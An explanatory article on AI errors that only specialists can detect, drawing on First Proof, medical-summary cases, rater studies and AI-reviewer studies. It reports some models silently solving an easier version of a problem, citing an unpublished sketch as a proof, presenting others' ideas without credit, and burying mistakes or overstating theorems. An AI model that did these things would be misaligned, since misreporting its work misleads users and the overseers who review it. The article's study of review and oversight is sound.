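# Errors in AI output that only narrow specialists can detect, and how to sample for them

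## What makes an error visible only to a specialist

A specialist-only error is a mistake in an AI model's output that people working in a narrow field can usually notice but reviewers outside it almost never do. Examples are a wrong dietary rule for one kind of cancer and a proof that breaks at a step only people in the subfield would think to question. AI developers judge their models largely by review. The reviewers are crowd raters, whom companies hire in large numbers through online platforms; AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output; the developer's own staff; and specialists, who are scarce and expensive. A review can contain only what its reviewers noticed, so a clean review doesn't rule out errors that none of them could have seen.

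A narrow specialist works in the exact subfield of the output. For childhood cancer, that means a paediatric oncologist, not just any doctor. A generalist reviewer is an educated person without training in that subfield. This includes most of a developer's own staff and many experts reading outside their subfield, such as a cardiologist reading about the pancreas. Whether an error is specialist-only therefore depends on who is reading, and the words "almost never" and "usually" leave the category's boundary imprecise.

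### What the flags count

To estimate how often a model errs, researchers start with a sampling frame, the full list of outputs from which they draw a sample for review. They may divide the frame into groups called strata, such as medical subfields, and sample each one separately. Often, an inexpensive first review, called a screen, sorts outputs into flagged and passed before specialists see any. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error, whether or not anyone notices it. A reviewer's catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real errors they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they flag.

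A review yields none of these directly. It yields the flagged share, the fraction of outputs that reviewers marked as wrong. Since every flag falls either on a real error or on a correct output,

flagged share = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate.

Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, and its reviewers catch 5% of the errors and never raise a false alarm. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong, but the reviewers flag only 10 and report an error rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. They can't detect the underestimate from this result alone, because a model with a true error rate of 0.1% and reviewers who catch everything would also produce ten flags. A bigger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong rate.

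The error rate is (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate), so the reviewers' catch rate and false alarm rate have to come from outside the review. If those two rates are equal, the error rate can't be calculated, because reviewers who flag correct answers as often as wrong ones will produce the same flagged share however many errors the model makes. A reviewer who judges by tone and polish may be close to this.

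The share of real-world outputs flagged as wrong can be misread in the same way. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three of them within a day over a sign error. That share, 0.4%, would be the error rate only if the right specialists had been able to read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

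Careful readers also raise false alarms. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. An early audit objected that a condition in the chapter on quantum games appeared to be reversed. The objection was plausible for the formula the auditor had, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The revised audit withdrew the objection.

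### What a reviewer has to know

Some errors are easy to spot for a reviewer who knows one particular fact. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The Guardian, which investigated the summaries, reported that specialists called this the opposite of the right advice. These patients often lose weight and need the calories to get through chemotherapy or surgery. General knowledge would lead a non-specialist to accept the advice, since doctors tell many people to eat less fat and the pancreas makes the enzymes that digest it.

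Another mistake from the same investigation was a summary that described the pap smear as a screening test for vaginal cancer. This error is medical, but it doesn't take a specialist to detect, because many people who have had the test know it screens for cervical cancer.

A missing warning is harder to see than a false statement because there is no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to know what ought to be there. The summaries of liver blood tests seem to have failed in this way; KFF calls them misleading and warns of false reassurance about serious illness. Google removed some of the liver summaries. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports Google's statement that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found many of them free of inaccuracies and backed by reputable websites. That may well be true of each sentence,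 but it does not answer the critics in the same article, who say that accuracy is not enough when context is critical. In the pancreatic cancer case, whether any of the clinicians treats that cancer matters more than how many took part.

Mathematics offers the best-documented examples of the other kinds, because its specialists wrote down what they saw and where. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a public challenge that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026. They posted ten questions from their own unpublished research, each with a known proof of roughly five pages or less, along with encrypted answers, and released the answers about a week later. They did not grade submissions, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which reports a later and more formal round, calls the first an informal experiment. But they had also put the questions to two public models,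 Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and each author commented on the best attempts at their own problem.

Several of the faults they describe breach a field's conventions. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of a proof for problem 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof. A generalist who followed the reference would find a real note by a famous mathematician stating the right result. To spot the error, they would need to know that mathematicians do not accept an unpublished sketch as grounds for a theorem. A subtler error appeared when Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, its mathematics agent, on the ten problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version's answer to problem 5 relied on an archaic sense of "slice filtration", a term from algebraic topology. The reviewers did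 not check the mathematics because the answer addressed a different question from the one the problem's author had asked.

Other errors are gaps at the hardest step of a proof. Problem 8 is whether a certain kind of surface, built from flat faces with four meeting at every corner, can always be smoothed without losing a geometric property. The models correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner and then claimed to join the pieces. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, knew there must be a gap before he found it, because the argument moved every corner and edge into a standard position and never discussed whether those choices were compatible. After a careful reading, he found the error in one of the two best solutions, which was the claim that neighbourhoods of the edges and corners can be chosen so that they don't overlap. They have to overlap, because every edge ends in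 a corner. A patient outsider can see the mistake once someone points to the sentence, but would have no reason to stop at that line when the rest of the proof is just as hard to read.

Specialists also need time for this. Three experts approved one of Aletheia's two answers to problem 8 on a quick reading. When they looked more closely, some found it sketchy in important places, and Feng and colleagues changed the verdict to inadequate. Seven mathematicians split five to two on the other answer. They agreed on the mathematical content but differed over how much detail a publishable proof needs, so a panel of experts may split even when no facts are in dispute.

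### Problem 2

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. When it posted the attempts, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company believed six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of those, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. By 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five. The company had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was wrong because of the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians.

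The problem comes from representation theory, which studies symmetries by turning them into matrices. The question is, roughly, whether one function can work for every member of an infinite family of representations. For each member, a second function must exist that makes a particular integral finite and nonzero. The problem is hard because the first function must be the same for every member. If it can vary, the problem is much easier and the solution is well known. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, found that some attempts by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved only this easier version, sometimes with no mention of the change.

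Its best attempt went much further. It chose a suitable function and, like Nelson's own proof, reduced the problem to the key step of showing that one remaining integral is not zero. The model then tried to show this by using a "standard" existence result to choose the second function so that the expression under the integral would be constant wherever it was not zero. But the condition it claimed from that result never holds. The passage looks like a routine citation to most readers, but a specialist can see the error from the smallest case, where the integral becomes a Gauss sum, a classical object in number theory whose terms typically vary.

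Nelson analyzed a public model's attempt. OpenAI did not say in its announcement where its own model's proof had failed, so the fault may not be the one Nelson found. The company's reversal does show that its staff had judged a wrong proof to be probably correct, even after getting some expert feedback.

### Work taken without credit

A proof can be correct and still present someone else's idea as new. Tamara Kolda judged the best AI answer to First Proof's problem 10 better than her own. She then searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the answer's main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited. The search takes seconds, but it requires knowing the right technical terms.

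The same fault caused a public dispute in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of its Astra model, each with a certificate in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. This check almost rules out a hidden gap, provided the formal statement means the same as the published theorem, but it can't establish who had an idea first. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat credit separately from correctness, and they found no surviving confirmed error of substance in any of the main results.

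Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians in two subfields raised that question within days. One result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator made in a 2016 paper and that OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He spoke of research misconduct. Another result shows that not every group (a mathematical object that describes symmetry) is "sofic", meaning that it can be approximated by simpler finite groups. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues recognised that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019.

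The sphere-packing complaint is the stronger of the two because it concerns the proof itself. In the group theory case, OpenAI's manuscript named the earlier theorems as the principal inputs to that part of the proof, according to HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network where one of the theorems' discoverers works. Fournier-Facio himself said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best with attribution in the paper. He objected to the announcement, which said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI has since removed that claim.

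OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, that the work meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it planned small updates to the paper. But Miller had not complained about correctness, and he disputes that the paper meets those standards. There had been a similar complaint in May, when Wood, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, said that very similar ideas in the literature had not been credited in an earlier OpenAI result.

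### Why developers miss the same errors

Knowing how a model works does not give its builders expertise in symplectic geometry or oncology. OpenAI wrote that the correctness of solutions to the First Proof problems is hard to establish without expert review, and one of its researchers recalled that the team was particularly pleased with two solutions from fields "familiar to many of us". Feng and colleagues report that a proof for problem 7 arrived late and that, with "limited internal expertise", they wrongly guessed it was incorrect. Reviewers who lack field knowledge can therefore judge correct work to be wrong as well as miss errors.

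An error that only specialists can detect may end up in a public announcement. In October 2025 OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) recounts that the model had found answers that were already on the internet. Weil deleted the post.

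Automatic tests do not catch all the errors that specialists can see, because somebody has to think of an error before writing a test for it. Google DeepMind prompted a model to check Aletheia's answers for logical fallacies, unstated assumptions, calculation errors, lack of rigour and imprecise citations. The prompt did not mention terms whose meaning has shifted within a subfield, and the model marked the answer that used the archaic slice filtration as correct. An instruction to check for this is easy to add now that topologists have pointed out the problem, but a longer list would not have caught every error. One answer to problem 7 relied on a rule about Euler characteristics (numbers that summarise shapes) that can fail for infinite objects. The prompt already covered unstated assumptions like this one, but the model called the answer fixable and returned a revised version. Experts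 later judged the solution critically flawed.

Developers correct the mistakes they recognise, so the errors that survive to release probably tend to be ones that nobody on their staff could see. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says that the models are not very honest: they may cite a theorem as stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Reviewers of human work also assume that someone fluent in a field's language has learned the field. Abouzaid described to Howlett how badly this assumption works for AI proofs: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

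## How well crowd raters and other generalists catch domain errors

Much of crowd raters' work on AI output consists of comparing two answers to the same request and marking the better one. Developers use these labels to rank and train models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined how much the labels depend on whom a developer hires. The main data came from MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers by six models, each judged by two crowd raters and two screened experts.

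When the two raters in a group disagree, a researcher needs a tie-breaking rule to turn their votes into one label, and the choice of rule can change the result. Jha avoided this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd raters agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd's label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these; the groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie on the rest of the 23.6%. Jha considers 9.2% a floor, because comparisons that split neither group are probably easier. That is not certain, since the share of opposite winners across the whole collection ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

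Jha then ranked the six models by each group's labels and got the same order both times. The same thing happened with MT-Bench, an older collection in which the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

### Why the ranking did not move

A model's place in the ranking depends on its average win rate, so disagreements between crowd raters and experts can cancel out. Suppose the two groups pick opposite winners in 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons. If the crowd favors the model in 46 of those and the experts favor it in the other 46, its win rate is the same with either group. If the split is 50 to 42, the win rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points.

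The MultiPref ranking of six models also stayed stable partly by luck. Two neighbouring models were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one changes places is 86%, and with twenty it is almost certain. The stable ranking of six models is therefore weak evidence that longer rankings are stable, and no evidence that the individual labels are right.

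Individual labels matter most in training. Developers often train a reward model on raters' comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then use it to score the main model's answers. The reward model may average out the crowd's random mistakes, but if the crowd regularly prefers the fluent wrong answer in one medical subfield, the reward model learns that preference. The same preference would barely affect a ranking over all subjects. Jha expects the disagreement to carry over into training but did not train a model to test this.

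Some direct evidence comes from a smaller setting. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, trained a classifier to decide whether a text agrees with its source. They used a group of AI models to find training labels that were probably wrong. Reversing or removing those labels improved the classifier's performance by up to 4%, while changing the same number of randomly chosen labels brought no such gain.

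AI judges, which developers use to save on human review, may already share the crowd's preferences. Jha had three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Those figures cover only comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. Over all comparisons, the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error reaches zero. A developer who tests an AI judge against crowd labels will therefore get a slightly higher score than expert labels would give. Jha guesses, but has not tested, that the cause is companies training such models on crowd preferences.

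The 9.2% shows that a developer can't swap one group for the other without changing the labels, but it doesn't measure how many errors the crowd missed. The labels record which answer a rater preferred, not which answers were true, and a rater may reasonably prefer a clear answer with a small error to a correct one that is hard to follow. The two experts on a comparison also disagreed with each other half the time.

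### Laypeople and experts on the same material

Differences in taste could explain much of that gap. If so, crowd raters should agree most with experts on questions where the experts agree with each other, since taste should matter least there.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, a crowd and several AI models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. The raters answered 21 questions about the replies. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

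An AI judge's agreement with the experts tended to be higher on questions where the experts agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions. For the crowd, the correlation was only 0.17. These estimates are rough with so few questions, but differences in taste don't easily explain the crowd's disagreement with the experts, because the crowd did not come reliably closer to the experts where the experts agreed. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that crowd workers tend not to read complex guidelines, and experiments in which most people, asked to write a comforting message, wrote a moderately empathic one. People who don't write better messages may not recognise them either.

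Errors in medical answers are closer to the kind only specialists can detect. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) took 30 random questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and collected answers to all of them from each of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each one.

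The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, and their completeness scores differed even more. The laypeople's average ratings for trustworthiness were nearly the same, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. They also found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, though the physicians had rated them the least accurate.

Across individual ChatGPT answers, the laypeople's trust had almost no correlation with the physicians' ratings of accuracy (0.03) but a clear one with their ratings of logical consistency (0.50). Apparently the laypeople could tell whether an answer was coherent but not whether it was true. For Gemini, however, their trust correlated with both accuracy and consistency, and for Claude with neither. The laypeople did agree with the physicians on how the three models ranked for giving clear steps to follow.

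Nobody asked the laypeople to look for errors, so these ratings don't give a catch rate. The physicians were mostly residents, in specialties that included general practice, dermatology, radiology and anaesthetics. One of the paper's example posts concerns gynaecological symptoms. On a question like that, most of the panel were close to generalist reviewers, and an error that only a gynaecologist would notice could be missing from both sets of ratings.

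*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier evaluation of 300 machine-written definitions of scientific terms. Two psychology PhD students marked whether each definition contained a factual error, and could search the internet when unsure. Their agreement was 0.466 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, as with kappa. Two medical students judged the 174 medical definitions and reached 0.682. A physics student and a physicist with a PhD judged the 42 physics definitions and reached 0.790.

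Agreement between raters is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since two people with the same misconception will agree. The physics raters both flagged 92.9% of their definitions, while the psychology students both flagged 54.0% of the full set. Florescu and colleagues do not report the psychology students' verdicts on the physics definitions alone, so the gap may mean that the physics definitions were worse, not that the physics raters caught more errors.

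Changing the raters also nearly eliminated a fourfold difference between two systems. In the original evaluation, both raters flagged 16% of the definitions from one system and 67% of those from the other. The psychology students both flagged 57% and 54%. Model rankings based on averages therefore don't always hold when the reviewers change.

### Tests with known errors

To measure a catch rate, a researcher has to know where the errors are. The simplest way is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, did this with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. In two of each participant's six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run. Participants were warned in the instructions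 that those checks covered only basic functionality.

One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the planted code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the mistake. To find it, a participant had to read the code closely, or think of testing a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners in Python resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Still, the result fits the mathematicians' experience with First Proof, in that familiarity with the tool did not replace knowledge of the subject. The 39% figure also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose,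 since the share resolved ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they did not see what it meant. Knowledge of the subject could matter both in thinking of a revealing test and in interpreting the result.

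The reviewers also rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. If a developer sent outputs to a specialist only when the first reviewer felt unsure, the specialist would not have seen most of these defects.

Larger numbers come from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a program's result is right. In one of the paper's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The AI-written assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it rejects a correct result when the list contains the same number twice. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers ten AI-written assertions each, balanced between correct and incorrect ones.

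The programmers caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions. If 2% of assertions were wrong, one such programmer checking 1,000 of them would flag about 10 of the 20 errors, along with about 255 correct assertions. AI-written explanations did not help overall. Programmers made worse judgments with poor explanations than with good ones, and they were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

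These programmers had at least some of the relevant skill. Crowd raters do worse, even on material that needs no special training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues) used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Crowd raters and people who had built summarisation systems had each rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Li and colleagues counted a summary as poor if the developers rated it 3 or below, then computed how many of the poor summaries the crowd had also marked down. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the share of good summaries that the crowd accepted.

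| Quality | Summaries the developers rated poor | Crowd catch rate | Crowd false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 22% | 18% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 17% | 22% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 30% | 23% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 17% | 14% |

The two rates are close in every row, so these ratings are nearly useless for estimating the error rate. On consistency (whether the summary states only what the article supports), the crowd marked down good summaries slightly more often than bad ones.

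A patient reader with the article at hand could check most of this, so a lack of special knowledge can't be the main explanation. Some of these raters were probably not reading closely. The collection covers older summarisation systems, but there is little reason to expect the same raters to notice a more fluent model's mistakes more easily. A low catch rate can thus come from carelessness or from ignorance. Better screening and pay may fix carelessness, but they don't give raters knowledge of a field like oncology.

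### What extra raters add

Hiring more raters for each output may compensate for weak ones, depending on how the developer combines their verdicts and whether the raters miss the same errors.

Suppose that five raters judge each output, that each catches 10% of errors, and that they do so independently, so that one rater's miss makes another's no more likely. Under a majority rule, at least three of the five must flag an error. With a catch rate *c*, the chance of that is

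10*c*³(1 − *c*)² + 5*c*⁴(1 − *c*) + *c*⁵,

which is 0.9% when *c* is 10%. The majority does far worse than one rater alone, because voting amplifies whatever most raters do, and most of them miss the error. Under an any-flag rule, a single flag is enough. The chance that all five miss is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the rule catches 41%.

False alarms add up in the same way under this rule. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, at least one of five independent raters will flag about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). In a batch of 10,000 outputs with a 2% error rate, the rules compare as follows.

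| Rule | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct outputs flagged, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20 | 490 |
| Majority of five | 2 | 11 |
| Any flag from five | 82 | 2,217 |
| Any flag from five who all miss the same errors | 20 | 2,217 |

The last row is the relevant one for specialist-only errors. Raters can average a 10% catch rate because each has a 10% chance of noticing any given error, or because they all notice the same 10% of errors and have no chance of noticing the rest. A single rater's results look the same in both cases, but in the second, five raters catch no more errors than one does, whatever the rule. Their false alarms needn't overlap, so the developer may still have to deal with more than two thousand of them.

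Real cases will usually lie in between. Suppose half the errors are visible to generalists, each of whom catches 20% of these, and the other half are invisible to all generalists. The average catch rate is again 10%. Five raters with an any-flag rule now catch 34% of all errors, twenty catch just over 49%, and no number of raters can catch more than 50%. The ceiling on the catch rate is the share of errors that at least one rater could have seen. A developer can get some idea of this ceiling by planting errors from the field and checking whether the fifth rater finds anything the first four missed.

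Nahum and colleagues tested both rules on 400 texts, each judged by three crowd raters for consistency with a source. They compared the combined verdicts with labels that experts had corrected. On a score that reaches 1 for perfect labels, the majority rule got 0.53, close to random, and the any-flag rule got 0.64. The any-flag rule did better, as the arithmetic predicts for raters who miss most errors, but 0.64 is still poor. In SummEval, Li and colleagues found that the average crowd rating was no better at identifying poor summaries than the best single rater, and slightly worse on three of the four qualities.

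### Where crowds match experts

Voting works well when most raters are right. If five independent raters each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right 84% of the time.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had raters read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" referred to several people, an unspecified person, or one specific person. Native English speakers without a background in linguistics got 69.0% right, and native speakers who declared expertise in the English language got 68.5%. The most common answer among 48 raters, who were the self-declared experts and a few local linguistics students, was right on 86.2% of the comments. On their own, even the better half of the attentive raters averaged only 78.5%.

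Experts and non-experts may have tied partly because the test of expertise was weak. Hartmann suspects that many people who ticked "English language" on the recruitment platform did not take it to mean linguistics. The local students, whom Hartmann chose for their results in linguistics classes, averaged 80.8%, although nearly all were non-native speakers. There were only seven of them, and their lead over the crowd was not statistically significant.

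Raters in the pronoun task also shared a mistake that voting can't remove. The instructions classed words such as "everyone" as plural, but many raters treated them as generic. Adding raters who reason the same way would only make that answer look more reliable. In this case the raters' reading was reasonable, and Hartmann revised the categories for future work.

Crowd labels also matched expert labels in *Why They Link* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts. Five crowd raters sorted 1,000 posts into six categories, such as promoting something or supporting an argument. At least four of the five agreed on 775 posts. The researchers, acting as the experts, labelled those posts themselves and agreed closely with the crowd (kappa 0.793). They did not make the comparison for the other 225 posts, which were presumably harder. Across all 1,000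 posts, the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.216.

To decide what "they" means or why someone shared a link, a reader needs the surrounding text and an ordinary command of the language, which most adults have. A linguist has better terms for describing the answer but isn't much better at finding it. By contrast, the wrong advice on fat for people with pancreatic cancer reads well, and nothing in the surrounding text shows that it is wrong.

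Careful recruitment probably helped as well. Lan and colleagues gave 200 experienced crowd workers a qualifying test, admitted the 143 who passed, and raised the pay with each batch. Nahum and colleagues set only minimal requirements, and their three raters agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance. Their workers who labelled more texts were also more accurate, either because they learned or because the careless ones left early.

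Raters classifying pronouns or links also expect to make a real decision each time, because every item belongs in some category. Reviewers looking for rare errors mostly see correct work, and their attention may fade. In the silent-defect study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

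Crowd raters sometimes fail because the task leaves out information they need. Lan and colleagues took 83 replies whose purpose five raters had been unable to settle, and showed the raters the post each reply answered. The same raters then reached a majority on 80% of the replies, and five new raters did so on 78%. The missing context was easy to identify because anyone can see that a reply answers an earlier post. A developer could also give crowd raters the fact that shows a dietary rule is wrong, but someone would first have to suspect the rule.

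## What AI judges catch and what they miss

An AI judge's training may have covered a fact that a crowd rater doesn't know, because models are trained on far more medical and scientific text than anyone can read. AI judges are also cheap enough to run on every output. Whether they can replace scarce specialists depends on which errors they miss, and on whether several judges miss the same ones.

### Planted errors in clinical trials

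An October 2026 preprint by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California reports the highest catch rates. The team extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers read three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained deliberate errors, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. Fifteen language models found between 53% and 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found the most, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report.

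Models might have seen the old papers in training, so the team also tested them on trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 caught 99% of the errors in these, which suggests that memory doesn't explain its score. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 94% and its GPT-6 Luna 86%. Progress has been fast. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), which tested how well models judge whether randomised trials follow reporting guidelines, still concluded that they could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method.

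The gap between 27% and 96% is harder to interpret, because the human figure is eighteen years old and the errors are mostly general ones. The rules for random assignment, for example, are the same in cancer trials and heart trials, so a good statistician could find a breach in either. The study therefore shows that AI judges are excellent at finding errors that somebody has already listed, but it doesn't test errors that only specialists can detect. A high average over 14 types of error may not carry over to other types. *PaperAudit-Bench* (January 2026), a test of error detection in research papers, found that leading models' sensitivity varied across types of error and sections of a paper.

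A judge's catch rate should be read alongside its false alarm rate, because a judge that raises thirty objections to every paper will catch most planted errors. Suppose a judge catches 96% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. In a batch of 10,000 outputs with a 2% error rate, it flags 192 of the 200 errors and 980 correct outputs, so only about one in six of the flags sent to specialists would be a real error.

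### Forty-five scientists rate the reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) reports a study in which specialists judged whether each of a reviewer's criticisms was right. The study covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the original peer reviews of each paper, and the manuscript was available as it stood before review. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed these pre-review manuscripts. The models could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published reviews.

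Forty-five scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct and rated the correct ones for significance from 0 to 2. For those that scored above 0, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

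| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini all lead the top-rated human in the last column, but only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant. All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human did, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more.

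Each AI reviewer was limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. This may have helped the AI, because a reviewer who submits only the four or five strongest points will have a better average than one who also includes small ones, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 to match or beat the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, and each of the other two models in just over 30%.

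The scientists' comments explain many of the incorrect or misplaced criticisms. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses into 16 categories, and the largest, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The criticism was accurate and would have been fair in some fields, but the specialist called it irrelevant because CERN keeps this material internally and the field does not expect authors to publish it.

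In the First Proof challenge, ChatGPT broke a norm of mathematics by citing a sketch on Martin Hairer's homepage as a proof. A judge that doesn't know a field's conventions can miss an error like this, and can also object to work the field accepts.

Another 37 comments contained errors that have little to do with expertise. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there, although the manuscript describes the correction and gives an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to details lost when a model's context window fills up and it summarises earlier material. A generalist could have caught the air-quality error by reading the methods section patiently.

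AI reviewers were better than people at tedious checks. The scientists praised their statistical scrutiny in 45 comments and their reading of the submitted code in 28. In reviewing a paper on simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. No other reviewer had noticed this. The specialist who rated the criticism admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long. Overall, 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The specialists judged 82% of these correct, though they were less often highly significant. An AI judge can therefore find errors that specialists can see but rarely look for.

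The models also missed many of the points that humans made. A single AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that specialists considered correct, important and well supported, and all three together raised 59%. Human reviewers miss each other's points too. Counting all criticisms, good and bad, a second human reviewer raised only 26% of the first one's, and a single AI reviewer raised 27%.

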